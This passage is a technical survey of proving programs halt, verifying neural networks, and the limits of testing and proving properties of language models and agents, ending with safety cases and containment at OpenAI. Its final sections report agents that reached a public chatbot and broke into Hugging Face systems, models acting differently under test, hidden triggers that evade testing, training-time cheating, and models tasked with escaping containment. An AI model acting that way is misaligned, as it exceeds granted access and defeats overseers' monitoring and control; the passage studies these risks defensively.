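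Pulse∞, a tool by Vanegue and colleagues, tries to prove that code can run forever, using a logic that Azalea Raad, Vanegue and Peter O'Hearn published in 2024. It follows each loop for a few passes, three by default, and reports the loop if the conditions that control it match those from an earlier pass. It analyses each function separately and stores a summary to reuse wherever other code calls that function, so the work grows much more slowly than the number of paths. On one 32-core server, it analysed the Linux kernel's 26 million lines in under 11 minutes.

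One of the bugs was in MP4Box, a multimedia program. A loop goes through the points of a drawing and moves ahead one, two or three places depending on each point's type. It has no instruction for an unknown type, so a file containing one keeps the loop at the same point forever. In libpng, a library for reading images, a function calls itself again whenever an interruption stops it from reading a byte, with no limit on the number of attempts.

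Across 23 open-source projects with 50 million lines of code, the tool raised 287 alerts, few enough for one person to check by hand. Of these, 39 (about one in seven) were bugs, and 36 were loops that programmers had meant to run forever, such as one that waits for the next event. Vanegue and colleagues report 203 false alarms, although the counts in their table leave 212. A false alarm can arise when a loop depends on a library function that the tool has not analysed, or on starting conditions that it has not captured. Adding descriptions of the missing functions by hand removes many of these alarms.

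The results for Pulse∞ do not show how many endless loops it missed. On OpenSSL, it raised 12 alerts when it followed each loop for three passes and 27 when it followed each for twenty. Code that raises no alert may still run forever, whereas an eBPF program that passes the verifier is supposed to end.

Meta has used the tool's endless-recursion detector to check programmers' changes to a codebase of hundreds of millions of lines. Vanegue and colleagues report that within a few weeks it stopped tens of faulty functions from entering the code, with almost no false alarms. Most of these functions were part of cycles of two or three functions that call one another, which are hard to spot when reading one function at a time.

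### Proofs written by AI

Most of the expense of projects like seL4 comes from writing proofs, and language models can now do part of this work. A separate checker rejects any incorrect proofs they write, as with the ranking functions in the previous section.

Progress has been quick but uneven. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed language models failing to prove a theorem from seL4, whose proofs rely on techniques and lemmas particular to the project. In the paper's method, a specially trained model proposes one proof step at a time, and fixed rules repair faulty steps. A few months later, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that general programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better in the proof assistant Coq than systems built specially for writing proofs. It also criticised the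 usual tests for omitting programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, which are among the hardest to verify.

It is uncertain how much work these methods save in verifying a new system. The tests consist mostly of theorems from finished projects, which people had already stated precisely, put in a provable form and confirmed to be true. On a new project, people still have to do that work, and success on single theorems is weak evidence of how many of seL4's 20 person-years a model would have saved.

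A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, it may correctly prove the wrong statement, and the proof assistant will accept the proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore recommends that people review and test specifications with particular care.

AI also produces software faster than anyone verifies it. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes agents that build whole operating systems from written specifications. The agents compile the code, run it, and review it against the specification, but they produce no machine-checked proofs.

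### Which cases get published

The seL4 team designed its kernel with the proof in mind, and Airbus already wrote its flight software in a restricted style. Their successes show that important programs of this size can be verified, but not how often an attempt on ordinary software would succeed. Teams also rarely publish papers about proofs they abandon. Even tools that score well on test programs may not be used in practice. AProVE came third in the 2026 termination competition, but its developers told Vanegue and colleagues that nobody had deployed it on real software. The developers of DynamiTe, a similar tool, said the same about theirs.

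The record of eBPF rejections is unusually open because developers explain their changes in public logs. However, it includes only programs that someone managed to rewrite, since abandoned programs have no change to record. Vanegue and colleagues published a full count only for open-source code. Their tool also raised hundreds of alerts on more than 50 million lines of code at Bloomberg and Meta, but they had examined only a small sample of those alerts.

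## Verifying neural networks of fixed size

A neural network of fixed size halts on every input. It consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A network with 13,000 weights does about 13,000 multiplications whatever the input, so proving that it halts doesn't require a ranking function. It is harder to prove that its output has some property for every input. For a network used to decide when an aircraft should turn, the property might be that it never indicates a clear path when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

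### Counting the inputs

A small classifier of handwritten digits takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each in one of 256 shades of grey. There are 256^784 such images, or about 10^1,888. Checking only images close to a given one helps little. If each pixel may change by at most one shade, there are still about 10^374 variants.

A controller with five inputs has far fewer possibilities, but still too many to check. If each input is a 32-bit number, there are 2^160 combinations, and trying them all at 10^18 a second would take about 5 × 10^22 years. A tester could instead try a thousand values of each input, which makes 10^15 combinations and takes about 12 days at a billion a second. This would leave the inputs between the chosen values unchecked, and the network may behave differently there.

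### Units that are on or off

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which returns a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A unit is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" when it is negative.

Each unit that is on passes its sum along, and each unit that is off contributes 0. So once we know which units are on, the output is a linear formula, a sum of constant multiples of the inputs. Linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can then quickly find an input that produces this pattern of on and off units and breaks the property, or show that there is none.

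A network with n units has up to 2^n patterns of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. As with the states of a computer, many of these patterns may never occur. For example, in a network with one input and a single layer of n units, each unit switches at most once as the input rises, so there are at most n + 1 patterns. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that solvers which simply go through the cases slow down exponentially in practice and can handle only very small networks.

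### Why checking is NP-complete

When linear inequalities define both the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs, determining whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class.

The short proof lists which units are on and which are off. A computer replaces each unit that is on with its sum and each unit that is off with 0, adds inequalities that keep the units in those states, and solves the resulting linear program. The proof doesn't give the offending input itself because an input made of real numbers might need endlessly many digits. *Reluplex* claimed NP-completeness in 2017. Sälzer and Lange revisited the claim in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), and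 their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies a bound on the length of the numbers, which the earlier argument lacked.

To show that the problem is among the hardest in NP, one turns logical puzzles into networks. Take a puzzle with yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The network receives each unknown as a number from 0 to 1, and small groups of units do the logic:

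- "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
- For "a or b or not c", let s = a + b + (1 − c). Then ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is 0 if s is 0, and 1 if s is at least 1.
- If there are n conditions, ReLU(total − (n − 1)) is 1 only if every condition has the value 1.
- The formula 1/2 − ReLU(1/2 − a) − ReLU(a − 1/2) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 excludes in-between values.

The network outputs 1 on some permitted input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast checker for networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most specialists think is impossible. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays this hard even when the network has just one layer and the properties to be checked are simple.

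### Networks that use few bits

Engineers often save memory and time by quantising a network, which means storing its numbers in a few bits, such as eight. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) that checking quantised networks at the level of individual bits is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. This suggests that quantising a network makes it harder to verify.

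Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that this reading is wrong. For a network that is already quantised, the problem is still NP-complete, even if the property refers to individual bits. An input that violates the property is proof that the property fails. This input is short because each number has few bits, and running the network on it confirms the violation.

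The PSPACE result requires two further conditions. The property must refer to individual bits, and the problem statement must give the network's weights in full precision and state separately, as an ordinary number, how many bits the arithmetic uses. Ten digits can specify numbers a billion bits long, so an input that violates the property can be exponentially longer than the problem statement. A time limit written in binary makes the halting question hard in much the same way. The NP-completeness result is the relevant one for an eight-bit network on an actual chip.

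Two problems in the same complexity class can still differ greatly in difficulty in practice. Henzinger and colleagues set out to improve verification tools for quantised networks because these tools lagged behind those for networks that use real numbers. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead", but their theorems do not predict how long such a tool would take on a particular network.

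### What rounding does to a proof

Most verification tools treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, but computers round them. For example, a unit that computes (x + 1) − x always returns 1 over the real numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so for this x the computer returns 0. A proof that the result is always 1 would therefore be correct for real numbers but not for the computer.

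The order of operations also affects the result. For the same x, adding 1 to x − x gives 1. Processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network. According to Alsmann and colleagues, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that this mismatch can invalidate formal guarantees.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, so they matter most when the output comes close to the forbidden region. A tool can allow for them by widening its bounds slightly at every step. The proof then covers the machine's rounded arithmetic, but it is a little harder to find.

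### Bounds and case splits on two units

The best tools avoid checking most of the 2^n patterns by computing bounds on the output. For example, a network might have one input, x, and two units, which compute ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x). The output is the first unit's value minus the second's. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each unit in turn. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound, but the upper one is too loose to prove the property. The first unit reaches 2 only when x is 1, and then the second unit is 1 rather than 0. The method treats the two ranges as independent, even though both units depend on the same x.

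The tool can now split the problem according to whether the second unit is on or off. The first unit needs no split because its sum is never negative.

| Case | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| Second unit off (x from −1 to 0) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Second unit on (x from 0 to 1) | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The "off" case is settled. In the "on" case the computed range still reaches 2, but both units now pass their sums along, so the output is (x + 1) − x, which is exactly 1. The property therefore holds in both cases. Repeating this procedure until every case is settled is called "branch and bound".

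Splitting the input range is another option. On a piece of width w in the "on" case, the interval calculation gives an upper bound of 1 + w. Two pieces of width 0.5 are enough to prove the limit of 1.5, and proving a limit of 1.1 would take ten pieces. If each of five inputs needed ten pieces, there would be 100,000 combinations, which is manageable. With 784 inputs there would be 10^784 combinations, so tools for image networks usually split on units instead.

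A better kind of bound makes splitting unnecessary in this example. The tool bounds each unit's value with one straight line above it and another below it, instead of a range of numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least x and at most (x + 1)/2. The output is x + 1 − ReLU(x), so it is at most x + 1 − x = 1 and at least (x + 1)/2, which is never negative. One calculation therefore gives the exact range, 0 to 1. The choice of line matters, because ReLU(x) is also at least 0, and using 0 as the lower line would give the output an upper bound of 2. Tools therefore search for good lines before they start splitting.

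### The aircraft-avoidance networks

In the study that made this field prominent, Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft and an intruder. It returns one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

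The Reluplex tool extends the simplex method for linear programming. It first treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that don't have to satisfy the ReLU function. It then looks for values that satisfy all the linear inequalities, and repairs the violated ReLUs one at a time. It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when repairs are not enough, and many units never need a split.

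Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that they always report a clear path if the intruder is far enough away. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs do not change the advice.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition uses ten ACAS Xu properties. Four are checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, which makes 186 cases. In 2025, three tools settled every case within the limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

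This gain is large, although some of it comes from faster hardware and developers have had years to tune their tools to these particular networks. A network with 2^300 possible patterns is now a routine test, but the general problem is as hard in the worst case as it was in 2017.

### VNN-COMP

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, held in Lisbon. For that edition, the organisers ran all the tools on rented Amazon servers. The detailed results below are from 2025, when seven tools took part in the final evaluation.

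A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" earned nothing. As in the termination competition, answering therefore raised a tool's expected score only if the answer was more than about 94% likely to be correct. α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, won. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. In the main track it settled 2,575 of 2,699 cases, or 95%, and the organisers found none of its answers wrong.

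That percentage is flattering, because 1,080 of the cases involve networks with only 4,000 parameters. The share settled varies widely between collections:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Time limit per case | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| cGAN (image generators) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | average up to 17 min | 100% |
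| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | average up to 20 min | 100% |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every case for generators with up to 68 million parameters and only five inputs, but barely three-fifths of the cases for vision transformers a thousandth of that size. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The organisers of the two collections also chose their cases differently. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify and images for which a search quickly found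 a counterexample. Without this filtering, the tool would probably have settled a larger share.

The properties within a collection also vary in difficulty. For VGG-16, some cases allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 pixel values, so the 100% does not mean that the tool can verify every such change.

Even the way a network is written affects the result of verification. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that could be either on or off. Of 220 cases built partly with ReluSplitter, α,β-CROWN settled 78%, and the next best tool settled 35%.

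Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight. One collection compares ordinary training with two methods designed to make later verification easier.

The competition also includes networks built from logical puzzles, much like those in the NP-completeness proof. Each puzzle has up to 100 unknowns, and three tools solved all 100 puzzles. An NP-complete problem can have many easy cases, and random puzzles of this size are often easy.

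### Wrong verdicts

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that a property holds is harder to check, because the competition does not yet require a proof. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds and no other tool finds a counterexample, the mistake goes unnoticed.

The SoundnessBench collection tests for this directly. It uses networks trained to have hidden counterexamples, so all 50 of its properties are false. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported that 12 of them hold, and CORA reported that 18 do. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but the team that developed it had also proposed the collection.

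Because of rounding, some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another, so the organisers scored the competition twice. They first accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly on their own machine, then rescored with an allowed error of one in a million. The 30 false claims on SoundnessBench earned points in the first scoring but counted as mistakes in the second.

A tool's share of settled cases means little without its error rate. On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties hold, which put it first in the strict scoring. The second scoring counted 19 of these answers as wrong and put NNV last. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

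Kaulen and colleagues say that the competition may eventually require tools to supply proofs when they report that a property holds. Validators could then check these proofs, as they do for termination tools.

### Proofs based on how a network works

Branch and bound doesn't require understanding what a network has learned. Gross and colleagues tried using such an understanding to shorten a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they trained small transformers to pick the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on how often the networks answer correctly.

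The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible sequence. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation required grows exponentially with the sequence length K. With 64 different numbers, there are about 17 million sequences of length 4 and about 10^18 of length 10.

A shorter proof starts from an explanation of how the network works. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to weight each item in a sequence. It can find the largest number by giving that number the most weight and then copying it to the output. The proof would check, for each pair of numbers, that the larger gets more weight by a minimum margin, and then that this margin is enough to make the output correct whatever else the sequence contains. With 64 possible numbers, there are only 2,016 pairs to check, however long the sequence is.

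This saving can make the proved accuracy lower than the true accuracy, because the proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out and so may fail to cover sequences that the network gets right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. This minimum is correct even when the explanation is poor, but it is then too low to be useful, and it moves closer to the true accuracy as the explanation becomes more faithful.

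Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network allowed shorter proofs, though they call the evidence preliminary. They could do little to shorten the part of the proof about how the network copies the number to its output. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern that an explanation could describe. Suppose a hundred such errors can each move the output by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, they will usually move it by less than 0.2 in total, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 1. Such errors build up as one part of the network feeds another.

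Each network had a single layer and lacked some standard parts of larger transformers, and the proofs revealed nothing new about how the networks worked. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers that use the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case guarantee with an estimate of typical errors. The result would be a well-founded prediction rather than a proof.

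### Stability near known inputs

Most of the image properties in VNN-COMP require only that a network's answer stay the same when a given image changes slightly. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by at most 1/255 of its range. In typical cases from MetaRoom, a collection that simulates a robot's camera indoors, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99% of the MetaRoom cases, but a real robot's camera moves much further.

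Each image needs its own proof, and a proof doesn't show that the network is usually right. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and they could be just as stable on images they get wrong. These properties are popular because they are easy to state. Nobody has a formula for "this image shows a cat", so the verifier takes a person's label for one image and checks that the network gives the same label to slightly changed versions of it.

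Properties can be broader when the inputs have a clear meaning. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of distances and speeds. Another collection, cersyve, covers every state of simple control systems within set limits. Its networks have at most six inputs and 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases.

Such proofs may also leave out other parts of the system. An ACAS Xu proof covers a single advisory, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Some tools, including CORA, can analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls, over a limited period. The bounds then have to hold through many passes of the network as the state changes, and any looseness in them can build up.

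In the safeNLP cases, a proof covers only part of the system that people care about. A language model, which the proof does not cover, turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network then classifies the list, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. It did so in 433 of the 1,080 cases. Some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a failure doesn't always matter. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

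## Language models and agents: too many inputs, and memory that can grow

A language model generates text one token (word fragment) at a time. For each token, a neural network of fixed size takes the text so far as input and gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a special end marker or reaches a limit. Each run of the network always halts, so generation can go on forever only if the surrounding program keeps looping.

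A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats such a model as a Markov chain with finitely many states. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Here the state is the text in the window, and each step adds a token.

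### Counting prompts and contexts

A vocabulary of T tokens allows T^K different texts of K tokens:

| Vocabulary | Length of text | Possible texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50,257 | 2 tokens | about 2.5 billion |
| 50,257 | 3 tokens | about 127 trillion |
| 50,257 | 20 tokens | about 10^94 |
| 50,257 | 1,024 tokens | about 10^4,814 |
| 200,000 | 1 million tokens | about 10^(5.3 million) |

The vocabulary of 50,257 and the window of 1,024 are those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The last row is closer to the size of current models.

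A service that answers a thousand prompts a second could try every two-token prompt in a month, but trying every three-token prompt would take 4,000 years. Twenty tokens make roughly one English sentence, and trying every prompt of that length would take more than 10^68 years even at 10^18 prompts a second.

Training covers very few of these cases. Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible steps for GPT-3 at about 10^9,632, while its training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens.

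Most possible texts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful ones at about T × b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given text. If b were 10, there would be about 5 × 10^23 meaningful prompts of 20 tokens, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take 16 trillion years. A checker also can't skip the gibberish, because users can type it, and sometimes do to make a model misbehave.

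### Why generation must end or repeat

Suppose the program always picks the most probable token and drops the oldest token from the window when it is full. The text in a full window then determines the next window. Since there are at most T^K full windows, the program must pick the end marker or return to an earlier window within T^K steps. If it returns to an earlier window, it repeats the same steps forever, like any closed machine with finite memory.

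Zekri and colleagues built an example small enough to list completely. It has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts. They trained a small transformer on a sequence of 40 digits and extracted its probabilities for all 14 texts. In the sequence, each digit is 1 if the sum of the previous three is odd, and 0 if it is even. A model that followed this rule exactly would behave as follows once its window was full:

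- From 001 it would go to 011, 110, 100 and back to 001.
- From 010 it would go to 101 and back.
- From 000 or 111 it would stay where it was.

There is no end marker, so it would never halt.

A run is proven endless only when the whole window repeats. Suppose that a model with a window of 1,024 tokens starts repeating "ha". After ten repetitions, the window still contains earlier text that could change what comes next. If all 1,024 tokens are "ha" and the model adds another, the window is the same as before, so the model will keep writing "ha" forever.

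This argument assumes that the same window always produces the same token. But rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, so the operator also has to keep the order of the arithmetic the same.

Many services instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. A repeated window then doesn't prove that the model will loop forever, just as a repeated state doesn't prove it for a machine that takes outside input. Zekri and colleagues proved that their Markov chain can get from any full window to any other in K steps, because every token always has a nonzero probability. They also proved that the share of time the chain spends in each window approaches a fixed value, whatever the prompt was.

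How quickly this happens depends on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. Their small model settled after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and after 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not settled after a million steps.

If the end marker has a nonzero probability in every window, a random run eventually ends with probability one, though possibly after a very long time. Software usually draws its random numbers from a deterministic generator with a fixed number of bits. Counting those bits as part of the state makes the system closed again.

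### What an output limit guarantees

Operators can make a model stop without any of these arguments by setting a maximum number of output tokens, which works like Ethereum's gas limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, every answer ends by the 4,000th token, whatever the prompt.

The limit does not control what the model writes before it stops. Running a deterministic model on one prompt shows whether it gives a forbidden answer to that prompt. Checking whether any prompt leads to a forbidden answer is much harder, and the proofs about small transformers do not extend to models of this size.

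If a model chooses tokens at random and every token always has some probability, the model can answer any prompt with any text within the length limit, including any forbidden text. The useful question is then how often it gives a forbidden answer. A particular 20-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one in a thousand will appear, on average, once in 10^60 answers. Some texts are impossible in practice because computers round the smallest probabilities to zero and many services discard unlikely tokens, but someone still has to check the rest.

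A small program around the model can guarantee some properties. For example, a filter that blocks every answer containing a certain password ensures that users never see that password written out, and a proof of this only has to cover the filter. But the model could still write the password backwards or describe it letter by letter, so "never reveals the password" is much harder to state precisely, let alone prove.

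### What a million tests can show

Developers mostly use sampling to estimate how often a model fails. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes N independent tests is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so a model with a failure rate above about 3/N would pass all N tests less than 5% of the time. After N tests without a failure, developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. The same rule gives the limit of 1.4 in a million for Pérez-Acle's random programs.

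After a million tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures over a billion uses. To bring the limit down to one expected failure in a billion uses, a developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure. Testing agents takes especially long because they may work on a task for hours. A million one-hour tests take 114 years of running time, although a developer can run many at once.

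The rule also depends on how the developer tests:

- The test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. A million tests in English are weak evidence about prompts in Welsh.
- The grader must recognise failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N.
- If the developer retrains the model after a failure, the old tests are no longer a fair sample, because the model may have learned to pass those in particular.

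A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so even a very large number of them may provide little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI has recommended that developers track how often this happens and set thresholds for blocking a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The rule does not bound the failure rate when an adversary chooses the prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains one particular sequence of five tokens. There are about 3 × 10^23 such sequences. A million test prompts, each 1,000 random tokens long, contain about a billion sequences in total, so the chance that they include the right one is about 1 in 320 trillion. The developer would almost certainly see no failures and could correctly report a rate below 3 in a million for random prompts, even though someone who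 knows the sequence can cause a failure every time.

Testers can do better than random prompts by looking for weaknesses and following up anything suspicious. Any failure they find proves that the model can fail, but if they find none, the 3/N rule does not apply, because the tests were neither independent nor a sample of future use. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, models can contain hidden triggers that no efficient test of their answers will find.

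### Adding memory outside the window

An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out its commands and returns the results. The commands may search the web, run code, or save notes to a file and read them later. By rereading its notes, the agent can use information that no longer fits in its context window.

A deterministic language model that reads texts of limited length is only a finite-state machine. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that adding an outside memory that can grow removes this limit in principle. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory that stores pieces of text under names, and used the combination to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine from its tape. The machine he chose has only 15 states and two symbols.

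The memory holds the tape, the position of the head, and one prompt for each of the 15 lines. Each cycle works like this:

1. The surrounding program fetches the prompt for the current line and inserts the symbol under the head.
2. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next line.
3. The program stores these changes and starts again, unless the next line is "halt".

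On line A, for example, the model must reply "write 0, move right, go to B" if the symbol is 0, and "write 1, move right, go to A" if it is 1. Each prompt begins with worked examples of such conditions. Schuurmans limited the surrounding program to simple text matching and counting, so that the ability to run any algorithm would not come from that program.

The model's prompts never include the whole tape, or even the head's position, so they stay short however long the tape grows. With 15 lines and two symbols, there are at most 30 different prompts. Schuurmans could therefore check every prompt the model would ever receive in this system, although the model accepts vastly more.

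Even if this complete check shows in advance that every reply is correct, it does not determine whether the system halts. If the outside memory is unlimited, the system can run any program, so an algorithm that could tell, for any starting contents of the memory, whether the system halts would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) treats the outside text matching as a weakness of this result, and claims universality without an external memory. Its method uses the text as the memory. The model's window moves forward through a long text while the model adds new tokens at the far end, so the tokens in between are stored until the window reaches them. This doesn't conflict with the argument that generation must end or repeat, because that argument assumes that the window always covers the latest tokens and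 that tokens that leave the window are lost.

### Real disks and the outside world

A real agent has a finite disk, so whether it halts is decidable again as long as the system is closed. But the agent has far more possible states than the model alone. A window of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 holds about 2.2 megabytes of information. A one-terabyte disk holds about 450,000 times as much and has about 10^(2.4 trillion) possible states. If the agent can rent more storage whenever it runs out, nobody can give a checker the number of bits in advance.

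Most useful agents also read websites and emails and run programs that other people wrote. An exhaustive checker would have to consider everything these sources might send, including messages meant to mislead the agent. A proof about an agent therefore has to assume something about the outside world, for example that the network blocks all traffic except to one server. If the assumption is wrong, the proof doesn't apply.

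Developers have already made mistakes of this kind. During a training task at OpenAI, an agent gained access to a public chatbot, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The agent's later actions could depend on the chatbot's replies, so a list of states that left out the chatbot would have been incomplete.

### Safety cases

Without a proof that covers the whole system, developers have begun to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why their systems do not pose an unacceptable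 risk. A safety case can therefore accept some risk of failure, whereas a proof that a program never does something allows no exceptions within its assumptions.

OpenAI's standard for release is similar. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. With harm on that scale, a failure rate of 3 in a million could be far too high, and ordinary sampling cannot show that the rate is much lower.

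In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

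The guidelines also set out who must examine a safety case, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team writes its case, a colleague from outside the team looks for gaps in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI plans to pause every run that the problem affects.

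This procedure resembles the review of a mathematical proof, but a proof assistant can check a formal proof mechanically, while the reviewers of a safety case have to judge how strongly the evidence supports its conclusion. Competent reviewers may disagree, which is presumably why each leader has a veto.

### Training, containment and monitoring

The technical part of an OpenAI safety case covers how the company trains a model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors what it does. During training, developers look for faulty tasks that reward a model for cheating and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI also required its GPT-6 Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Such evaluations only sample a model's behaviour, which limits the evidence they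 provide, and OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

OpenAI therefore relies heavily on containment during training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since decided to train its most capable models without live internet access. It runs them in restricted environments on virtual machines and cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. This brings the system closer to the closed machine that the theorems describe and makes it possible to list what the model can reach.

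OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. An escape reveals a gap that engineers can close. If no model escapes, a more capable one might still find a way out.

Monitoring a model doesn't require predicting what it will do on every input. OpenAI monitors Astra's full runs, including the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Under the guidelines, a training run should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. This pause is like a watchdog timer, and engineers can test it as ordinary software, but it works only if the monitor detects the problem.

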